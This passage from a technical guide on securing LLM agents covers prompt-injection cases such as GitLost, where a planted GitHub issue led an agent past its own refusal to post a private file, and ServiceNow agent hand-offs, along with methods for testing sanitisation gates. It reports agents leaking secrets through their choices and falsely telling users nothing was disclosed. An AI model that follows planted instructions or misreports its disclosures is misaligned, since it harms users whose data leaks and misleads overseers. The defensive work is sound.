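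Both repositories belonged to the researchers, so GitLost was a demonstration and nobody lost any data. Two months later, Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed reports of a real attack. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often, because Levi was looking for one version that succeeded and could keep trying until he found it. The demonstration also doesn't show how many organisations have workflows with the same access. A company can use the report to check for this setup, but not to estimate its chance of being attacked.

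GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a workflow can read other repositories only if its owner supplies an access token for them, so the setup was not the default. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) accordingly describes the workflow as misconfigured. That is partly fair, since an agent that answers strangers in public should not be able to read everything the organisation owns. But GitHub supports this kind of access, and a company might have a good reason to use it, such as letting an agent consult internal documents to answer questions better.

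### Why the checks let the comment through

The only guardrail that Levi clearly describes defeating is the model's own refusal. GitHub's documentation suggests why the other checks would not have stopped the comment:

| Check | Fixed code or model | Probable reason the comment passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start the workflow | Fixed code | The automation that assigned the issue had permission |
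| Read-only access for the agent | Fixed code | The agent only had to read the files |
| Kind, number and target of requests | Fixed code | The workflow allowed one comment on the issue that started it |
| Text cleaning | Fixed code | A README file is ordinary text |
| Secret removal | Fixed code | The file contained none of the workflow's own secrets |
| Detection | Language model | The detector looks for leaked credentials, and a private document is not a credential |

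By default, the first check allows only users with write access to a repository to start its workflows, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. The check applies to whoever caused the event, but a stranger can write the text that the agent then reads. If an automation assigns every new issue, anyone who opens an issue can in effect start a workflow with the automation's permission.

A GitHub filter might also have helped. In public repositories, it automatically hides content from the agent unless an owner, member or collaborator wrote it. It is unclear whether the filter was on during Noma's test. Even if it was, it screens what the agent fetches with its tools, and the issue that starts a workflow may instead reach the agent in its initial prompt.

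The gate therefore seems to have worked largely as its designers intended. They had acknowledged in the specification that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. The code checks tested only the comment's form and destination, which were both acceptable, but the comment was harmful because of where its text came from.

### Rules for moving private data into public places

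Code can prevent the leak, although Noma's researchers argue that it cannot fix the flaw, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Under confidentiality labels like those in FIDES, the agent could have followed the planted request and still been unable to post the private file. The researchers are probably right about the injection itself, since the agent has to read issues to answer them.

In March 2026, GitHub announced plans for controls that distinguish between public and private repositories. By October, its specification described a default rule that stops private workflows from writing to public places. Authors can opt a workflow out of the rule, but it will then not compile in strict mode.

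The timing does not establish whether this was GitHub's response to GitLost. The code change that let authors opt out came on 12 July, six days after Noma published its findings, but the underlying protections were already in GitHub's specification by then, and the discussion of the change does not mention GitLost. Noma had proposed a simpler step, which was to warn in the documentation about the danger of sharing keys between repositories. As of July, GitHub had not added the warning, according to The Next Web, and had not replied to questions from The Register, a technology news site.

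The new rule may not cover Noma's setup either. GitHub says the rule applies to private workflows, but Noma's workflow ran in a public repository with a token for a private one. The code change also mentions a setting that seems to restrict a workflow to public repositories, which would be more relevant here. Repeating Noma's attack on the current version would show whether it still works.

A rule based only on where data comes from is also blunt. The support agent's job is to read private tickets and write public reports, so the company would have to opt out of the rule before the agent could do anything. The customer's key would then be protected by the same checks as before. Such an organisation needs a narrower exception, such as permission to publish only four fixed fields from a private ticket.

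### Routes that avoid the queue

A gate protects only the data that passes through it. The specification describes two other ways a hijacked agent could influence later steps. GitHub's designers identified both threats themselves rather than from reported attacks.

The first route is stored data. Workflows can save files for later runs, so an agent that has read a stranger's issue could leave false information for a later run that handles only trusted material. That run might act on it without seeing the issue. GitHub gives each of four trust levels its own storage. A run can read what was saved at a higher trust level, but not at a lower one.

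The second route is the agent's working folder. When an agent proposes a code change, a program with write permission has to find the folder that contains the right repository. It can read a configuration file inside the folder, but the agent can write to the same disk and could create a folder that passes for a different repository. GitHub's program therefore first checks a list that the compiler produced before the agent started. It searches the disk only for repositories that are not on the list, and even then checks the target against the author's permissions. According to the specification, a fake folder could still redirect a permitted change in some cases.

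GitHub's threat model does not cover covert channels, such as information hidden in the timing of requests. This is sensible for a gate that allows 65,000 characters of free text, because an attacker would have little reason to use a slower channel.

### Agents that pass work to other agents

The gate in GitLost checked the wrong properties, whereas the ServiceNow agents that AppOmni's researcher exploited passed work to each other without a gate.

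In both systems, checking the permissions of the user who starts a run does little to protect against instructions that someone else has planted in the text the agent processes. ServiceNow's agents normally act with the permissions of the user who starts the conversation, so the instruction planted in a support ticket ran with the permissions of the administrator who had the ticket processed.

ServiceNow responded only by clarifying its documentation. AppOmni recommended that companies require human supervision for powerful agents and put agents with different duties in separate teams, so that an agent that sorts tickets cannot call one that edits records. Separate teams would have blocked this attack even if the injection went undetected. Supervision is a weaker protection because people readily approve requests.

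A gate between the agents could have allowed some cooperation. If the gate let the ticket sorter pass on only a category and a ticket number, the sorter could still send work to the right agent. The second agent would need its own protection when it opened the ticket, because the ticket would still contain the planted instruction.

The security firm Prompt Armor reported a similar hand-over failure in a workflow of OpenAI agents, where one agent's unfiltered output carried an injection to the next. Prompt Armor also has security products to sell, but designers can easily check their own systems for this mechanism. Like GitLost, both reports are evidence that a route exists, but they don't indicate how often attackers use it.

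In the clearest case of real disclosure, coding agents put companies' screenshots in public repositories without an attacker's involvement. The rate of such disclosures can't be calculated because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without publishing anything private. But the case suggests that companies should test their gates on ordinary tasks as well as on attacks.

### Separating web research from private data

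In its guidance for developers who use deep research, its tool for long research tasks, OpenAI suggests splitting sensitive work into two runs. The first does the public research, and the second can read the private data but has no access to the web. The split is meant to avoid the lethal trifecta, since instructions on a malicious web page could lead the agent to include customer data in its next search or in a web address that it opens.

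OpenAI's arrangement puts the phase that reads private data last, rather than first as in the support agent, so private data never has to pass through a gate to reach a phase with web access. An injection from a web page can still enter the second run through the research notes. It could distort the final report or add a malicious link, but it could not make the second run search the web, because that run has no web search tool. OpenAI also advises developers to screen links before anyone opens them.

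This split is simpler and probably safer than trying to clean private data before web research, but it suits only some tasks. A sales agent that looks up each customer online needs some private details, such as company names, before it can search. The developer would have to pass those details to the web phase and would need a gate for them. OpenAI presents the split as good practice but gives no measurements of how much it reduces successful attacks.

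### Why Salesforce turned masking off

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, had a tool that replaced personal details with placeholders before sending text to a language model, then restored the details in the model's answer. The company turned this masking off for Agentforce, its platform for building agents, because it made the agents less accurate.

The decision is understandable, because placeholders make it harder for an agent to compare two names, notice that an address is incomplete or pass a phone number to the right tool. GPT-4o had similar trouble with the handles in FIDES. Newer models should do better, so a decision based on older ones may be worth revisiting.

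Salesforce's masking also had a narrower purpose than a sanitisation gate. It hid personal details from the company that runs the language model and restored them before the answer reached the user, so it would not have stopped an agent from sending those details to the wrong person. Turning it off exposes more data to the model provider, and the significance of that exposure depends largely on the provider's contract and security.

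Salesforce's account is a real example of a company giving up a protection because it reduced usefulness, something benchmark scores can only predict. The account does not establish how much masking reduces accuracy in general. The support company could avoid much of this conflict by masking only what the task doesn't need. Its developers can fix an export fault without knowing the customer's name, whereas a sales agent will struggle if it doesn't know who it is writing to.

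## Testing a particular gate before relying on it

Published results come from other people's agents, so a company that wants to rely on a gate has to test it with its own data, tools and models. It makes sense to look for ways round the gate first, then test the parts made of ordinary code, which take little effort to check. The tests that need hundreds of model runs can come last.

### Paths that go round the gate

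The search can start from the list in *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) of seven ways sensitive data can travel through a group of agents: final outputs, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data that tools return, shared memory, logs and saved files. In one of the paper's examples, a scheduling agent's appointment confirmation contained no sensitive data, but the agent's message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

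One study measured leaks of private data through three paths in 4,979 runs with five models from 2024. Data leaked into final outputs in 27.2% of runs, into shared memory in 46.7% and into messages between agents in 68.8%. At least one path leaked in 68.9% of runs. The paper reports that checking only final outputs misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is 68.9% minus 27.2%, so it is a share of all runs. Such a check would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. The study counts unnecessary sharing between agents as a leak even if no outsider sees it. That definition is strict for general use but suits a gate, because a gate's job is to limit what the action phase receives.

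The support company's list might look like this:

| Path | What could cross | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report | Anything in the ticket, account record or log | The gate |
| Shared working folder | The log file, including the key | Separate storage for each phase |
| Long-term memory | The planted forum advice, saved as a fact | No access to the analysis phase's memory |
| Debugging logs | Complete prompts | No tool that can read them |
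| Cache of tool results | The original ticket | A separate cache for each phase |
| Error messages | A rejected value, quoted in full | Fixed error codes |

A list based on design documents will miss anything the code does unexpectedly. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw, the agent platform that Cheng and Tsao used, and collected 446 published advisories about its flaws. Some involved paths that a gate's designer could easily overlook, such as an outsider's text reaching the logs, a folder's name becoming part of the agent's standing instructions, or a web address ending up in an error message.

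The researchers wrote search rules based on advisories published before April 2026 and tested them on 217 later ones. The new rules raised the share of later flaws detected by two standard code scanners, from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. The researchers counted a warning anywhere in a file changed by the eventual fix as a detection, so some of these detections may be coincidences.

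When Zhang and colleagues ran the rules on a current version of OpenClaw, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings, and only 6 of the 50 they examined were genuine. A company can therefore expect to spend most of the review dismissing false alarms. They also found that information leaks are hard to catch with fixed rules, because code that logs a secret can look just like code that logs harmless data.

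A test run can catch some of what the scanners miss. The company can put a unique made-up value in every input, run the analysis phase, and then search for those values in everything the action phase can read. A copy anywhere except the gate's output means the list is missing a path.

### Bad values sent to the verifier

The support agent's schema allows only 3,200 different reports, so a tester can submit all of them and confirm that the verifier accepts each one. The tester should then try reports that break the schema slightly, such as one with a fifth severity, an unknown version, a missing or repeated field, or a permitted word with an invisible character added. The verifier should reject them all. Because the verifier is ordinary code, it should return the same result every time, so testing each report once is normally enough.

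Variations that look harmless can also leak data. If the verifier accepts the four fields in any order and forwards the record unchanged, a hijacked analysis phase can choose among 24 orders. That raises the number of possible outputs to 76,800 and the capacity from 11.64 to 16.23 bits, so the customer's key could leak in 8 runs instead of 11. If the verifier also ignores case, the word "critical" alone has 256 spellings. To prevent this, the verifier should build a new record from its own copies of the permitted values. The tester can submit the same report in several orders and spellings to check that the outputs are identical.

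These tests can't reveal a false value in a permitted field.

### Forced errors

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. A company can find out which one it has by triggering a rejection and checking whether the system can still take the action.

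For the support agent, the tester can shut down the verifier during a run, make it time out, or have it return an empty or garbled answer. The tester should then check the bug tracker itself, because a log entry reading "blocked" doesn't prove that nothing was posted publicly. GitHub's workflow, which opened a pull request after its detector produced no result, would have failed this test.

Timing can also cause failures. A tester should change a report after the gate approves it but before the action phase files it, since approval ought to cover only the exact text the gate checked. Ten of the OpenClaw advisories concerned this kind of gap between checking something and using it. The tester can also stop the program after it files a report but before it records the filing, because it may file the report again when it restarts. Jarmak recommends giving each action an identifier that stays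 the same across retries, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Without one, a crash could cause a second analysis of the same ticket and give an attacker another 11.64 bits.

### Paired runs that change only the secret

A tester can check noninterference between the key and the report directly by preparing two copies of a ticket that differ only in the key, sending both through the analysis phase and the gate, and comparing the reports. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which one such comparison proves a leak. An agent has to summarise an email that contains a planted instruction, and it makes a web request containing the user's account number. When the test is repeated with the same email and a different account number, the request changes.

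Usually the result is less clear, because a language model can produce different reports from identical tickets. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) deals with a similar problem in benchmarks by first measuring how often the result changes in a plain rerun. Testing a gate requires the same baseline. If the tester runs each version of the ticket 50 times and the agent rates the fault "critical" 10 times with one key and 14 times with the other, the difference could easily be chance. A gap as large as 10 against 25 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A tester who compares many fields and keys will get a few such results by chance and should confirm them with new runs.

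*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a careful version of this design. Agents read a private fact on one website, such as the user's occupation, then did a task on another site where some options suited particular occupations and at least one was general. The user had told them not to reveal personal details. The researchers tried every possible value of the private fact, shuffled the options, and ran each combination three times. They also ran sessions in which the agent had not seen the fact.

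The agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose a given option only 1.2% of the time when it didn't match the secret, so the result can't be due to a fixed preference. They revealed the secret by what they clicked, without having to type it. Someone testing the support gate should therefore compare the ratings and categories in the reports as well as any text.

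Paired runs cover only the tickets and keys that the tester tries, so they will probably miss a leak that occurs only with one rare error message or with keys that start with certain digits.

### Planted markers

A simpler test is to put a made-up key in the log and search for it afterwards. *AgentSecBench* uses this method and explains its main limitation: finding the key proves a leak, but the search can miss a leak if the model paraphrased or encoded the key.

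Its results also show why the tester should search both what the action phase receives and what it publishes. In one test, a document instructed two small models to output a marker. Neither did, even with no defence and the marker visible to them, so checking only the output would have given a perfect score to a gate that did nothing.

The search should cover fragments of the marker and common encodings. Because the tester knows the exact value, searching for it directly is better than relying on general-purpose tools. *PRISM* (2026) reports that several scanners and a language-model judge each caught fewer than 10% of leaks between agents. For facts that can be reworded, such as the customer's trade, *PrivacyPeek* has a sensible scoring rule that counts partial matches, paraphrases and explicit inferences as leaks, but not a mere mention of the category.

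Even a good search may miss a leak if it tries too few requests. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, trained language models on made-up secrets and, to varying degrees, taught the models to refuse to reveal them. They tried the same 4,096 kinds of request on each of 48 combinations of secret and model. In 30 of these, at least one request extracted the secret. A tester who had picked 256 of the 4,096 at random would have missed the leak in about 41% of the 30 cases. If only one request works, a tester picking at random would need to try 3,892 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

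The models had memorised these secrets, so the numbers don't apply to a gate, but a gate could have rare leaks too. Feng and Stiller also found that running requests in groups of eight instead of one at a time changed the verdict in one of the 48 cases. A company should therefore test its gate with the settings it will use in practice.

### Recovering a withheld attribute

A marker can't show whether readers could work out the customer's trade from other details. To check this, the tester gives a language model the gate's output and asks it to infer the trade, as the attackers did in the re-identification studies. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attacker's aim as maximising accuracy across all users and attributes.

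The result has to be compared with both the model's accuracy when it guesses without seeing the report and an attacker's accuracy on the original text. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) uses the second as its baseline. Suppose the model names the right trade for 20% of customers by guessing, 90% from the original tickets and 34% from the reports. Its accuracy is 70 percentage points better than guessing with the tickets and 14 points better with the reports, so the gate has removed four fifths of the advantage the tickets gave.

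Even if the model does poorly on average, one customer's trade can be obvious from the report, so the tester should read every case in which the model was both confident and correct. The result applies only to the model used. A stronger model, or one that can search the web, may do better.

### Audits with an attacker who adapts

In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) tested agents against attackers that adapt their approach. One language model played an assistant whose data carried labels showing what it could share. Another played an attacker and planned each question based on the previous answers. A third, the auditor, had the secret and checked after every turn whether it had leaked. Each test covered 20 people and allowed up to 100 turns per person. The assistant ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from 2024.

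The researchers compared two kinds of adaptive attacker with attacks that treat each question separately, based on Bagdasarian and colleagues, and attacks that hold a conversation, based on Abdelnabi and colleagues. The table shows the share of people whose secret leaked.

| Secret | Separate questions | Earlier conversational attack | Two adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 15% | 55% | 65% and 75% |
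| Confidential meetings | 0% | 0% | 35% and 45% |
| Other job interviews | 0% | 0% | 55% and 55% |

In ordinary conversations, the assistant usually finished its task within five turns and leaked nothing. Both the earlier attacks and normal use would therefore have suggested that it could keep meetings and interviews secret.

Attackers extracted the medical history of 55% of people using a model with 8 billion parameters, 65% with 32 billion and 90% with 70 billion. An audit that finds no leaks is therefore weak evidence that a gate will stop attackers with better models than the auditor's.

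Das and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could infer a secret that the assistant never stated. In one case, the assistant mentioned a prescription for an antidepressant and the attacker correctly inferred depression. To measure gradual leakage, they compared how likely the attacker thought the right answer was before and after the conversation. The two attackers inferred the mental health condition of 70% and 60% of patients. But the attacker also wrongly diagnosed every patient who had none, so a fair test has to include people without the attribute.

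The length of the test matters too. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, 62.2% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, and later turns, which followed set patterns, added little. In the disclosure audits, however, the attacker that planned several steps ahead was most likely to succeed after 10 to 20 turns, so a short test may miss what a patient attacker can do.

The support agent's gate releases one report and doesn't answer questions, which makes this kind of attack harder. But attackers could practise by filing tickets from their own account, reading the public reports and improving the text before planting it on the forum. An audit should let a language model practise the same way with perhaps 100 tickets, then check whether the reports together reveal the key.

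### Ordinary tickets

The company also needs to know how much less useful the gate makes its reports. It can process the same past tickets with and without the gate and have developers judge whether each report lets them find the fault. Comparing results ticket by ticket, as Jarmak recommends, is more precise than comparing two overall scores, because some tickets are hard either way.

Suppose that out of 200 tickets, 14 fail only with the gate and 4 fail only without it. The success rate is then 5 percentage points lower with the gate. If the gate made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time, so the gate probably does lower the success rate. The developers should also check these reports for private details.

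### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each run leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this, a test in which no attacks got through would happen less than 5% of the time. Lim and colleagues give bounds of this kind for SPILLWAY, which let through no attacks in 105 trials on the smallest set of tasks and none in 2,847 overall. The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for a company with 100,000 tickets.

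| Clean trials | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks in 100,000 tickets at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | About 14,000 |
| 105 | 2.8% | About 2,800 |
| 2,847 | 0.1% | About 105 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 |

Ruling out a leak rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a leak. At one minute each, these would take three weeks on one machine. A single leak raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the company would then need about 47,000 trials to rule out the same rate.

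The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Running the same 100 tickets 300 times gives 30,000 results but little evidence about other tickets. Lim and colleagues treated their 2,847 trials as independent, but these were 949 pairs of task and attack, each run on three models. Counting each pair once would raise the bound from 0.1% to 0.3%.

The calculation doesn't work if an attacker chooses the inputs, because the bound applies to the average leak rate over the kinds of input that the tester sampled. If one wording in a million makes the gate leak, 30,000 random trials will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds that wording can use it every time. In the disclosure audits, the earlier attacks on the interview agent caused no leaks among 20 people, which gave an upper bound of 14%, but the adaptive attackers succeeded 35% to 55% of the time. SPILLWAY's 0.1% bound also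 didn't hold for the PISmith attacks, which succeeded 0.6% of the time.

Testing every input on a list doesn't solve this either, because an attacker can use one that isn't on it. Feng and Stiller extracted a secret with a separate search even though all 4,096 listed requests had failed when run individually. The verifier still enforces the capacity limit, so the company should use clean trials to estimate accidental leaks, and rely on the verifier and on removing secrets to protect against attackers.

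### Retesting after a change

A gate that works with one model may not work with another. MELON, a defence that Lim and colleagues compared with SPILLWAY, detects hijacks by rerunning the agent with the user's request hidden. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped every attack on Slack tasks, but with Qwen3 8B, attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time, about the same as the 44.8% with no defence.

Not every change calls for every test:

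| Change | What may stop working | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | Resistance to planted text; quality of reports | Markers, paired runs, attribute recovery, adaptive audit, ordinary tickets |
| Schema | The limit on capacity; protection against identification | Bad values, attribute recovery, ordinary tickets |
| Tool | The list of paths; checks on targets | Path search, markers, forced errors |

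The company should keep its old test tickets to catch faults that return, but add new ones each time it tests the gate, because designers tend to adjust a gate until it passes the tests they know. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by testing their rules only on advisories published after they had finished writing them. The company can do the same with tickets that arrive after it has settled on a design.

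### What human reviewers add and miss

People can catch leaks that automated judges miss. In each of two sets of 20 conversations from the disclosure audits, human annotators found one leak that the auditing model had missed. The model had required more detail before counting the medical history as revealed. Including these two leaks would raise the success rates in the first row of that table from 65% to 70% and from 75% to 80%.

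Reviewers are much less useful against hidden codes, because a report that encodes part of the key in its severity rating looks normal. People also approve requests too readily, as the study of permission requests in Anthropic's coding agent found.

An agent's own account of what it disclosed can mislead a reviewer. The agents that Shahriar and colleagues tested leaked a secret in 4,663 sessions. In 34.5% of those sessions, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. A reviewer should therefore see the exact report and its destination, not the agent's description of them. The reviewer also needs a list of what the gate should have withheld, because details such as "organ builder" look harmless on their own.

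The company can test its reviewers by slipping bad reports into their queue and counting how many they stop. It needs to add enough of them that a single miss has little effect on the measured catch rate. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a typical sample of 100 contains only two, and missing one changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 bad reports in the queue, each miss would change it by 2.5 points.
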